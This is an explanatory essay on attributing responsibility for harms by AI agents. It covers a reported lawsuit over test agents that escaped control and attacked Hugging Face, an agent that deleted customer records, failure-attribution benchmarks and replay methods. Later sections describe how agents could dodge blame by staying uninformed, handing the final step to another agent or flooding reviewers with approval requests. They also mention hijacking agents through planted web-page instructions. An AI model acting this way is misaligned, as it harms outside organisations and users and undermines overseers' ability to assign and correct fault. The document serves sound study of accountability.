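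As in the deletion case, the degree of blame depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose the tests had a 20% chance of leading to an attack on some outside organisation, and better precautions would have reduced this to 2%. OpenAI's degree of blame for an attack on some outside organisation would then be 0.18. If one in ten such attacks would have been on Hugging Face, OpenAI's degree of blame for an attack on Hugging Face would be 0.018. The broader description suits Bonta's nuisance claim better because that claim is about danger to the public.

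Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" combines two accusations. Continuing may have been reckless if OpenAI noticed the warning signs and ignored them, but only negligent if it missed them. An internal record of who saw the signs, and when, could help decide between the two.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about or should have discovered before the July tests are evidence that it should have expected this attack, because the epistemic conditions use probabilities from before the action. Researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That would support Bonta's case if the company knew or should have known about this at the time.

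An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he said the suit singled out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a poor answer to the claim of foreseeability, because OpenAI could have anticipated a problem that every major lab has identified.

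It also does not help much that other companies may have been equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Most other tugboat owners did not provide radios either, but Hand reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

OpenAI could also argue that the agents' deliberate decisions broke the causal link between its tests and the attack. Courts sometimes accept this argument when another person's deliberate act leads directly to the harm. They are less likely to accept it when the defendant should have guarded against that very act, and a company testing how well its agents can hack should guard against a hacking attack.

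## Finding the responsible step in an agent's record

Before a court can decide what a developer should have foreseen, an investigator has to find out what the developer's agents did and which steps mattered. Researchers have tried to automate part of this work. In automated failure attribution, a language model called a judge reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step at fault.

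### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains records of 184 runs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question about the real world. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and lasted up to 130 steps.

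Three experts labelled the records. Each took a third of them, named one agent and one step per run as responsible, and marked the 15% to 30% of cases they were unsure about. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per run. The experts based their labels on reading the records, not on reruns with the error corrected.

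Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge. When given a whole record at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It was better at finding the right step when it went through the record one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it still identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

Failing a task is different from causing harm. A wrong answer may hurt nobody, and the agent in the deletion case could have repaired the test system and still destroyed the customer records. A benchmark of this kind would count that run as a success and so leave it out. The judge also has to choose among the agents in the system, so it can't answer that the user granted too much access or the developer left out a check. Failure attribution can help show what an agent contributed, but it doesn't divide responsibility among the agent, its user and its developer.

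### Accuracy in late 2026

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, get much better results from GPT-4o by having it work backwards. Their method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then picks up to four candidate steps and asks the model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

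In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, whole record at once | 51 | 14 | 53 | 4 |
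| GPT-4o, step by step | 26 | 15 | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 67 | 50 | 74 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 short runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, together about half the benchmark. Each Magentic-One run therefore accounts for 3.6 percentage points, and the difference between 39% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

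Judges name agents more reliably than steps, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. Even the best judge in the table picks the wrong step in about three out of five Magentic-One runs. That error rate is far too high for assigning blame under a cautious rule such as Blackstone consistency, but an investigator can still use an approximate answer to decide where to start reading. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once in the 2025 tests, its answer was within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs.

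Accuracy also depends on run length. In the original tests, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA's step accuracy holds up relatively well on long runs, but they had only 9 to 11 runs of each length. EMFA's agent accuracy drops on some of the longer runs.

Fuller records make the responsible step considerably easier to find. The Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not what it was responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably find the fault from such records in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs. Their best judge that only read records found the right step in 30% of these runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the description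 of the system's setup was also removed. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. When the judge could also rerun the system to test its guesses, step accuracy rose from 30% to 33%.

Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. Chen and colleagues measured how well their experts agreed before discussing the cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

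### What the judges respond to

Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activations of seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the faulty step from these activations. With the largest Qwen model they tested, the best prompt identified the faulty step in 14% of short runs, and the probe identified it in 48%. They conclude that models often encode the answer even when their output doesn't identify it.

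To get the Qwen model to name the faulty step, researchers identified attention heads (components that determine which earlier text the model draws on) that focus on that step. They combined these heads' votes and fed the result into other heads that shape the model's answer. This raised the model's accuracy from 14% to 30%.

The probes are weaker evidence that a model represents which step caused the failure. In models of this type, the activations at a step depend only on the text up to that point. A probe therefore has no information about what happened afterwards and can't measure whether the step made a difference. It may have learned what experts tend to label as a mistake.

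*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how well a judge can do on such cues alone. It examines Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. The benchmark's makers take a successful run, inject one error and keep the result only if the run then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives the labels a firmer causal basis than expert opinion. But in the two text-based systems that record the agents' reasoning, a classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs, relying heavily on common words such as "already" and "now".

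In one of those systems, injecting an error also left the later steps without any recorded reasoning. Judges trained on these runs found nearly every error, but the share they found fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps. For untrained judges, the share fell by at most 9 points, though they had found fewer than 60% of the errors before the change.

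The responsible step is harder to find in naturally occurring failures than in injected ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on words and fragments of words. It found the right step in 91% of the injected failures but only 27% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. The natural runs were longer, averaging 27 steps instead of 6, which explains part of the gap. The lower figure is the better guide for a real incident.

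The scoring rule can mislead too. On another benchmark, the judge has to name every faulty agent. Xu and Gao found that blaming all the agents scored 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When only a completely correct list counted, blaming all the agents scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

### Definitions of the step at fault

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest. This is a but-for test applied to one step at a time, so every label contains a causal claim about how the rest of the run would have gone.

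That claim depends on assumptions about the later steps. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this makes almost any first mistake decisive, even one the agents noticed and fixed, because a run with no further mistakes will normally succeed. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step. This is closer to the usual but-for test, although a correction may then only raise the chance of success.

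*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the cause of a failure may be an early decision whose consequences become visible only many steps later. Chen and colleagues define the step at fault as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which strictly means the earliest step after which every continuation fails. This definition resembles the NESS test, because the earlier steps were not sufficient for the failure until this step was added. However, NESS would also count the other necessary steps in that sufficient set, while this definition picks only the step that completes it.

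The strict version almost never applies when chance remains because, as with guarantees in stit logic, any remaining chance of a good outcome rules it out. In the deletion case, the loss became inevitable only when the backup failed, which was not a step by any agent. Language model output is also partly random, so a later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. Treating all this chance as settled in advance doesn't help, because the failure would then have been inevitable from the first step.

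Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by considering each agent's role. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. They place the fault with the verifier, because the run could still have been saved until that point. This is useful for deciding what to repair, but the label then depends on a judgement about each agent's duties. If the developer in the deletion case had included a check and it had missed the deletion, this method would place the fault with the check instead of the agent's guess, although the agent would have been just as careless.

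*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes a third definition, in which the responsible step is the latest one where a new decision makes a measurable difference to how often the run fails. To test a step, Shah has the agent decide again at that point, lets the run continue, and measures how often it fails. Shah picks the latest step because a new decision also changes everything that follows, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter.

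The definitions can give different results for the same run. In the earlier example of the careless memory note, suppose the agent deletes the volume on Thursday half the time if it has the note and never if it doesn't. This time it deletes the volume, and the backup fails. The last two columns assume that nothing after the two errors depends on chance.

| Definition | Note, then deletion | Two errors, either one sufficient | Two errors, both needed |
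|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would rescue the run | the note | neither | the first |
| Earliest step after which every continuation fails | neither | the first | the second |
| Latest step at which a new decision would help | the deletion | the first | the second |

When either of two errors would have been enough to cause the failure, correcting only one does not prevent it, as with the two assassins. Neither error is then decisive under the first definition, although the benchmark requires an answer.

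When a failure requires two errors, each definition assigns responsibility to only one of them. Shah proposes the Shapley value as a remedy. In a simulated test, two steps each went wrong 30% of the time, and the run failed only if both did. Drawing both steps again after a failed run would lower the failure rate from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the two errors together account for 0.91. Shah's method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split.

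### Replaying a run with one step changed

An investigator can test a causal claim by restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should provide evidence from such a test, or use a method that such tests have validated.

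In the deletion case, an investigator could restore the moment before the deletion and have the agent issue the command with and without a check. The data would be lost in about 5% of runs with the check and 50% without it. Twenty runs of each version would be enough to detect this difference about nine times out of ten, using a standard statistical test at the 5% level. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more runs, about 2,000 of each version if the check only reduced the rate from 50% to 45%.

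The number of runs needed also depends on where the reruns start. If the investigator restarted the whole task with broad credentials, the agent would rarely delete anything, and the deletion rates would be 0.01 and 0.001. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 1,500 runs of each version.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that the repaired step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several repairs for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 20% of the time, then with five repairs the method would count an irrelevant step as responsible with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Comparing the repaired runs with unchanged reruns would reveal this problem.

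Even a million replays could not show whether a check would have saved these particular records, because the loss rates only place the probability that it would have between 0.9 and 1.

A replay can also mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Investigators should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, since replays can agree with each other and still share an error.

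Changing an agent's history without changing the world can be misleading too. If an investigator deletes a false note from the agent's memory but leaves the damage the note led to, the agent faces a situation that was very unlikely to have arisen. To measure the note's full effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the agent wrote it.

Hosted language models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness, so Shah recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the original actions. Shah's method also doesn't cover real tools with side effects. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file are irreversible, which rules out repeated trials on the live system. They instead score each step by how much more likely training made the agent to take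 it. This needs no replay, but it measures how good a step looked, not whether it caused the failure.

### The cost of exact answers

Degrees of responsibility are hard to compute even when the causal model is completely known. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler et al., 2014) analyses the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. To show that a single event was a cause, one must find *some* set of other changes that makes it critical, then confirm that the outcome still occurs under *every* partial version of those changes if the event stays in place. This makes the problem Σ₂-complete, which is probably harder than the NP-complete problem under the modified definition. If several events can form a cause together, one must also rule out every smaller combination.

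Finding the degree of responsibility takes only a few more questions of this kind. The degree depends only on k, the number of other changes needed, so one can repeatedly ask whether k is above or below the middle of the remaining range, halving the range each time. With 1,000 variables, this takes about ten questions. But no known method answers such questions quickly in all cases, and finding the degree of blame requires answers for every situation the party considered possible.

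*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* proposes an approximate search. Each path through the search tree selects a time, an agent and an alternative action, then either stops or adds another change. The program simulates the changed run and returns more often to branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility. Once a set of changes reverses the outcome, the program skips larger sets that contain it, because they would include unnecessary changes.

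In ten-round versions of two card games, the search found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps for Euchre and more than 6.2 billion for Spades. Both searches considered at most four changes at once. When the program had to infer the background chance from the record, its largest error was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of runs, which is still large on a scale from 0 to 1.

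Applying this to AI agents would be much more expensive. If each simulated step required a one-cent call to a language model, 420,000 steps would cost $4,200. An agent can also write almost any command, while a card player has at most ten cards to choose from.

### What a record has to contain

TraceElephant's records include the task, the system's design, each agent's instructions and tools, the full input and output of every step, and the available tool logs. These records are enough to look for a faulty step, but questions about users and developers require more information. The table shows what information each family of accounts would use.

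| Item in the record | Stit logics | Actual causation | Degrees and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options available at each step | what the agent could have guaranteed | alternatives to test | the best alternative and its cost |
| Information each party saw | what the party knew | whether it would have acted on the same information | how likely harm should have seemed |
| Permissions, and who granted them | which commands would have worked | the user's contribution | how much narrower access would have reduced the risk |
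| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | which options the agent had at the time | what to restore for a replay | failure rates for that version |
| Approvals and safety checks | who could still have stopped the action | which checks ran and what they found | who accepted the risk |

The options an agent had are the hardest item to record, because a log normally contains only what the agent did. A list of its tools and permissions is a reasonable substitute. The record should also include what people saw when they approved a step. If an engineer clicked "approve" after seeing only the words "clean up volume", the record should contain those words, since they determine what the engineer could have known.

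Some of the evidence also predates the run. The developer's release documents would include its decision to ship without a check and any test that revealed the 2% deletion rate. An investigator who has only the agent's log would find the deletion but could easily overlook the developer's role.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

The victim of an agent may not know which person or company deployed it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) study how to find this operator in *Who Owns This Agent?* The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor that hosts the language model can see the account and the model's inputs and outputs, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The source of the attack on Hugging Face became clear only when the findings of that company's investigation and OpenAI's were combined.

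Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sides with a marker. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. The body then asks the vendor to search its logs for the marker within a short period. The vendor's logs must contain the input, output, time, session and account for every call to the model.

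This works almost perfectly when the operator isn't trying to hide, but a malicious operator could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes before the model sees them. The marker can then be a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so that removing them would also make the agent worse at the task.

The method doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers. It also requires reaching the agent while it is active, so it may be too late for an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds and stops. A successful search identifies an account, but not who was at fault. If an attacker hijacked the agent by planting instructions on a web page, the account holder may have been careless at most.

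## Whether agents should be designed to weigh their own responsibility

An investigator can assign responsibility only after the harm has happened, but some researchers want agents to predict what they would be responsible for and count that against an action before taking it. Beckers wrote his definition of responsibility partly for this use. He suggests that a natural way to implement it is to require AI systems to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

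### Anticipating responsibility in temporal logic

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that needs no probabilities. It describes outcomes in a temporal logic, which can express statements such as "the agent deletes nothing until someone confirms". The agent's strategy specifies its next action for each possible history of events. The environment consists of chance and all other parties, and the designer can add assumptions about how it may behave.

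As in stit logic, an agent is actively responsible for an outcome if it guarantees that outcome and could have avoided it. It is passively responsible if the outcome occurs and another strategy would have avoided it with the environment behaving the same way. De Giacomo and colleagues add a stricter kind, *inexcusable* passive responsibility, which also requires the other strategy to avoid the outcome whenever the agent's own strategy does. An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if it would be responsible under at least one possible behaviour of the environment.

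(The version published in 2025, *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, calls the stricter kind "strong" passive responsibility.)

In their example, a robot looks after a plant that needs water exactly once, on a day when it may rain. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and rain falls in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, because it could have left the plant alone. But it has an excuse, since leaving the plant alone would have failed on a dry day. A robot that waters the plant both morning and evening has no excuse, because that is too much water whether or not it rains.

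De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent avoids inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is "best-effort", meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. A best-effort strategy always exists, so an agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility.

In the deletion case, stopping to verify always protects the records, while deleting might lose them, so deleting is inexcusable however unlikely a loss is. The agent's guess that the volume held test data does not excuse the deletion. The developer's failure to include a check is also inexcusable, because a check never causes a loss in this case and sometimes prevents one. But if the developer could also have withheld the agent, even shipping it with a check would be inexcusable.

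The results depend heavily on how the designer states the outcome to avoid. Suppose that outcome is "the data are lost or the fault is still there tonight", and the agent asks for confirmation but gets no reply. Waiting is then certain to produce the outcome, while deleting might avoid it, so waiting would be inexcusable. To prevent this, the designer has to list data loss as a separate outcome and give avoiding it priority over finishing the repair.

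The time needed to check whether a strategy is best-effort can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the outcome's description, so in the worst case a slightly longer description squares the time. The time grows much more slowly with the size of the strategy, but the designer has to write the strategy as a finite-state machine. Designers can do this for the software that controls an agent's permissions, but not for a language model.

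### Trading reward against a share

Mu and Najib use probabilities and let responsibility compete with other aims. Each player in their model maximises

utility = expected reward − λ × the player's Shapley share of responsibility

where λ is the weight the designer gives to responsibility. Players may choose at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state of the game.

One player's best choice depends on what the others do, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can increase its own utility by changing only its own strategy. Their method first finds the strategies that meet a stated requirement, such as avoiding a crash, and then keeps those that are equilibria. (Their worked example is unreliable. It gives the first of two vehicles no responsibility even when neither brakes, although by their own definition its share is 0.64.)

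They prove that a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial space for outcomes defined by reaching or avoiding certain states. The memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description, but the running time may still grow exponentially. The description must list every state, action and probability, and calculating the shares for 20 players involves about a million groups. The result is useful to a designer studying a small model of a system before release, but it does not give a working agent a practical way to decide whether to delete a volume.

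### When a fair share is too small a penalty

Suppose losing the data is a harm of 1 and deleting the volume without asking has a benefit of 0.3. Assume again that the user and the developer have already been careless and that the agent knows what the volume holds. Deleting has an expected harm of 0.5, so the agent should ask. Whether it asks depends on which measure of responsibility the developer puts into its objective.

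| What the developer charges the agent for deleting | Charge | Saving minus charge | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full difference it makes to the risk | 0.5 | −0.2 | asks |
| Beckers's degree of responsibility | 0.5 or more | −0.2 or less | asks |
| Shapley share | 0.175 | 0.125 | deletes |
| Average participation | 0.167 | 0.133 | deletes |
| Banzhaf index | 0.1375 | 0.1625 | deletes |
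| Active responsibility only | 0 | 0.3 | deletes |

The Shapley value splits the loss among three parties, but the agent's decision determines whether there is any risk at all. An agent that bears only its share of the loss will therefore delete the volume whenever deleting saves more than 0.175, although deleting is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.5.

Raising λ does not solve the problem in general. A λ of about 2.9 would raise the agent's charge to 0.5. But if the developer had included a check, the agent's share would be 0.025 and the expected loss 0.05. With the same λ, the agent's charge would be about 0.07, so it would stop to ask even when deleting saved 0.06 and was the better choice.

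Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce an agent's blame when the alternatives are costly, which causes a different problem. The agent's saving counts twice, first as a reward and again as a reason to reduce its blame. With N at 0.6, the discount reduces the charge from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent deletes the volume.

The Shapley shares also lead to a bad equilibrium. Suppose the user and the agent choose at the same time, and each saves 0.3 by being careless. If both are careless, each bears a loss of 0.175 and still gains 0.125, so neither has a reason to change. Together they save 0.6 and cause an expected loss of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.1. If one of them were careful, they would save 0.3 and cause no loss, for a net gain of 0.3.

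If each of the two parties pays the full difference it makes, there is an equilibrium in which one is careful and the other is careless. In another equilibrium, each is careless 60% of the time, so both are careless in 36% of cases. Even good incentives may therefore not be enough if the parties can't agree on who should take care.

Economists have found the same conflict between dividing a total and giving good incentives. In 1982, Bengt Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, a team that divides exactly what it produces among its members cannot give all of them the right incentive to work. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in 1989 that splitting strict liability among several wrongdoers also generally leads to the wrong level of care. A negligence rule can work better, because the only careless party must pay for all the harm. This rule would not help with the deleting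 agent, since the other two have already been careless and would share the liability.

A court dividing compensation has to make the shares add up to the total, but a developer choosing training penalties does not, because nobody pays or receives them. Penalizing each of the three parties for the full difference it makes would add up to 1.45 for an expected loss of 0.5. That total would be unfair as compensation but is acceptable for training. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise warn that assigning too little blame can have adverse effects if agents then face no penalty for bad behaviour.

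### Avoiding responsibility instead of harm

De Giacomo and colleagues want an agent to anticipate responsibility so that it can avoid exposing itself and others to blame and sanctions. But an agent can sometimes avoid blame without preventing any harm.

In an example from *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023), an agent compares two plans by listing every harm it might be responsible for under each. The first plan causes exactly one of three harms, depending on what another agent does. The second always causes the two worst harms. If the agent could have avoided each harm some other way, the first plan's list has three entries and the second's has two. An agent that considers only these lists chooses the second plan, although it is worse in every case. Adding up the harms within each possible outcome, instead of across all of them, avoids this mistake.

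An agent can also leave the last step to someone else. Suppose it writes the delete command into a script that a second agent runs without reading. The risk is still 0.5, but the first agent is no longer actively responsible even for the deletion itself, because the second could have refused. Its Shapley share also falls from 0.175 to about 0.13, because there is now a fourth party. Counting the full difference in risk against the first agent removes this advantage, provided the developer calculates the risk from the second agent's real behaviour. Treating cooperating agents as one party would also work.

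An agent can gain by staying uninformed when the rules treat knowledge as a condition of fault. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the volume holds live data, so it believes that deleting the volume carries a risk of 0.005. Under a rule that, like Broersen's threshold, forbids only actions with a believed risk of 0.02 or more, it may delete the volume and save 0.3. If it looks first, it will find live data one time in a hundred and have to stop, which reduces its expected saving to 0.297 even if looking uses no resources.

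If the agent is instead penalized for expected harm, looking gains it 0.002 on average, because in that one case in a hundred it avoids a penalty of 0.5 and gives up a saving of only 0.3. It could still reduce its penalty by underestimating the risk, so the developer should calculate the penalty from the probabilities a reasonable party would have assigned, as with the fresh copies in Anthropic's investigation. De Giacomo and colleagues' concept of inexcusable responsibility also discourages deliberate ignorance, because looking first and deleting only test data is at least as safe as deleting blindly. But it would require the agent to look even if that took a week.

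Needless requests for approval are a third way to avoid responsibility. An agent that tries to avoid all passive responsibility has a reason to ask whenever it cannot rule out harm. Definitions that place the fault with the last party who could have prevented the failure strengthen this incentive, because they shift the blame to whoever approved the action. Suppose a reviewer who gets one request a day catches nine dangerous deletions in ten, but one who gets fifty catches only one in ten. The risk from a dangerous deletion then rises from 0.05 to 0.45 with the extra requests, while the agent can cite an approval every time. The developer can counter this by penalizing the agent for using the reviewer's time and by calculating the risk from the reviewer's real error rate.

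### Checking an agent against fixed obligations

A developer could instead decide in advance what the agent must and must not do, and check whether it complies. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for contracts between two parties that act at the same time. A contract consists of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and may include reparations, which are duties that apply after a violation.

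In one example, two robots have to lift packages together. If one does not help, it gets a second chance and violates the contract only if it fails again. The logic records each party's attempts separately, so if one robot tried to lift and the other did not, the record shows which one failed to cooperate. The logic can also count each party's violations to compare different runs.

A contract for the deletion case could prohibit the agent from deleting a volume before reading its contents, require the user to answer questions within an hour, and require the agent to report any violation at once. These terms would counter the forms of avoidance described above. The agent could not gain by staying uninformed, because it would have a duty to read the volume, and adding more parties would not reduce that duty. The contract could also specify which actions need approval, so that the agent has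 no reason to ask about the rest.

This approach has two main weaknesses. First, a contract covers only what its writers anticipated. An agent forbidden to delete a volume might overwrite it instead, whereas an agent that predicts losses could recognise that both actions are dangerous. Second, Kharraz and colleagues count a prohibition as violated only if both parties enable the action. An agent that attempts a forbidden deletion therefore has not violated the prohibition if the hosting system blocks it. Developers should still record such attempts, because the block may fail next time.

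Verification also requires a system that can be described as a finite-state machine, and the work can grow exponentially with the length of the contract. As with best-effort strategies, a developer could verify the software that grants permissions and requires confirmations, but would have to monitor the language model while it runs.

### What responsibility adds to minimising expected harm

An agent that weighed expected harm against its saving would also have asked before deleting the volume, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Penalizing an agent for the full difference it makes always leads to the same choice as penalizing it for expected harm. The full difference is the expected harm of the chosen action minus that of the safest alternative. The safest alternative's expected harm is the same whatever the agent chooses, so subtracting it cannot change which action is best. A developer who wants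 an agent to weigh its responsibility therefore has to show that departing from expected harm sometimes improves the agent's choices.

Weighing responsibility can prevent harm when several agents would each be enough to cause it. Suppose two agents can each send a command that deletes the volume, and each saves 0.1 by sending it. If each expects the other to send the command, neither adds any expected harm by sending it too. Both may then send it, saving 0.2 in total and causing an expected loss of 0.5. Holding each agent responsible for the full difference it makes to the expected harm doesn't prevent this, because that difference is zero. The Shapley value assigns each agent 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 it would save, so both refuse.

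The Shapley value is thus a better incentive than the full difference an agent's action makes if either agent's action is enough to cause the harm. It is a worse incentive if the harm happens only when every agent is careless. Holding every contributor responsible for the whole expected loss would work in both examples, but it would also deter agents from useful actions when the loss was going to happen anyway.

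If both agents run the same model, the developer can get the same benefit without any notion of responsibility, by comparing the expected harm when all copies send the command with the expected harm when none do. A notion of responsibility is more useful when the agents belong to different developers and nobody chooses a policy for all of them.

The best argument for designing agents to weigh their own responsibility comes from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. In it, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) prove that if every agent follows a plan for which it anticipates no passive responsibility for an avoidable harm, the harm will not occur. This holds even if the agents don't communicate and none of them could prevent the harm alone. The proof works because whenever an avoidable harm occurs, at least one agent contributed to it and could have anticipated passive responsibility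 for it.

The theorem is correct, but it requires every agent to follow such a plan, and there may not be one. For example, if two agents have to save a file in the same format without communicating, either choice could be wrong. A suitable plan can also be useless. Two self-driving cars at a junction can avoid all responsibility for a collision by never moving, but each is then actively responsible for not getting across. Parker and colleagues also prove that every agent has a plan free of *knowing* active responsibility, but this is a weak assurance because an agent meets that standard as long as it can imagine one situation in which its plan would do no harm.

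There is little experimental evidence. Parker compared several decision rules by simulating pairs of agents with four actions each, in 100,000 random games per pairing. One rule used responsibility to minimise the agent's worst possible regret. When both agents had the same values, pairs using this rule scored 21.9 on average, pairs using an optimistic rule that assumes the best case scored 33.2, and a planner that chose both agents' actions scored 48.5. With a partner that acted at random, the responsibility rule scored 13.7 and the optimistic rule 9. Parker did not test an agent that maximised expected value, which would do at least as well on average as any other rule against a partner known to act at random.

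Another possible benefit is restraint. An agent that minimises all expected harm might revoke a colleague's access because the colleague sometimes makes mistakes, whereas an agent that considers only the harm it would itself cause would have no reason to do so. But this advantage disappears if the agent also weighs passive responsibility, which includes failing to prevent harm, because an agent with broad credentials could prevent many harms. A prohibition on changing other people's access would be a more reliable restraint.

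Agents under one developer's control can be designed to minimise the expected harm of their whole policy, with verified prohibitions on irreversible actions. This is simpler than having them weigh their own responsibility, and harder to exploit. Anticipated responsibility is more promising for agents with different owners, but only if the measure of responsibility also counts harms that would have happened without the agent.
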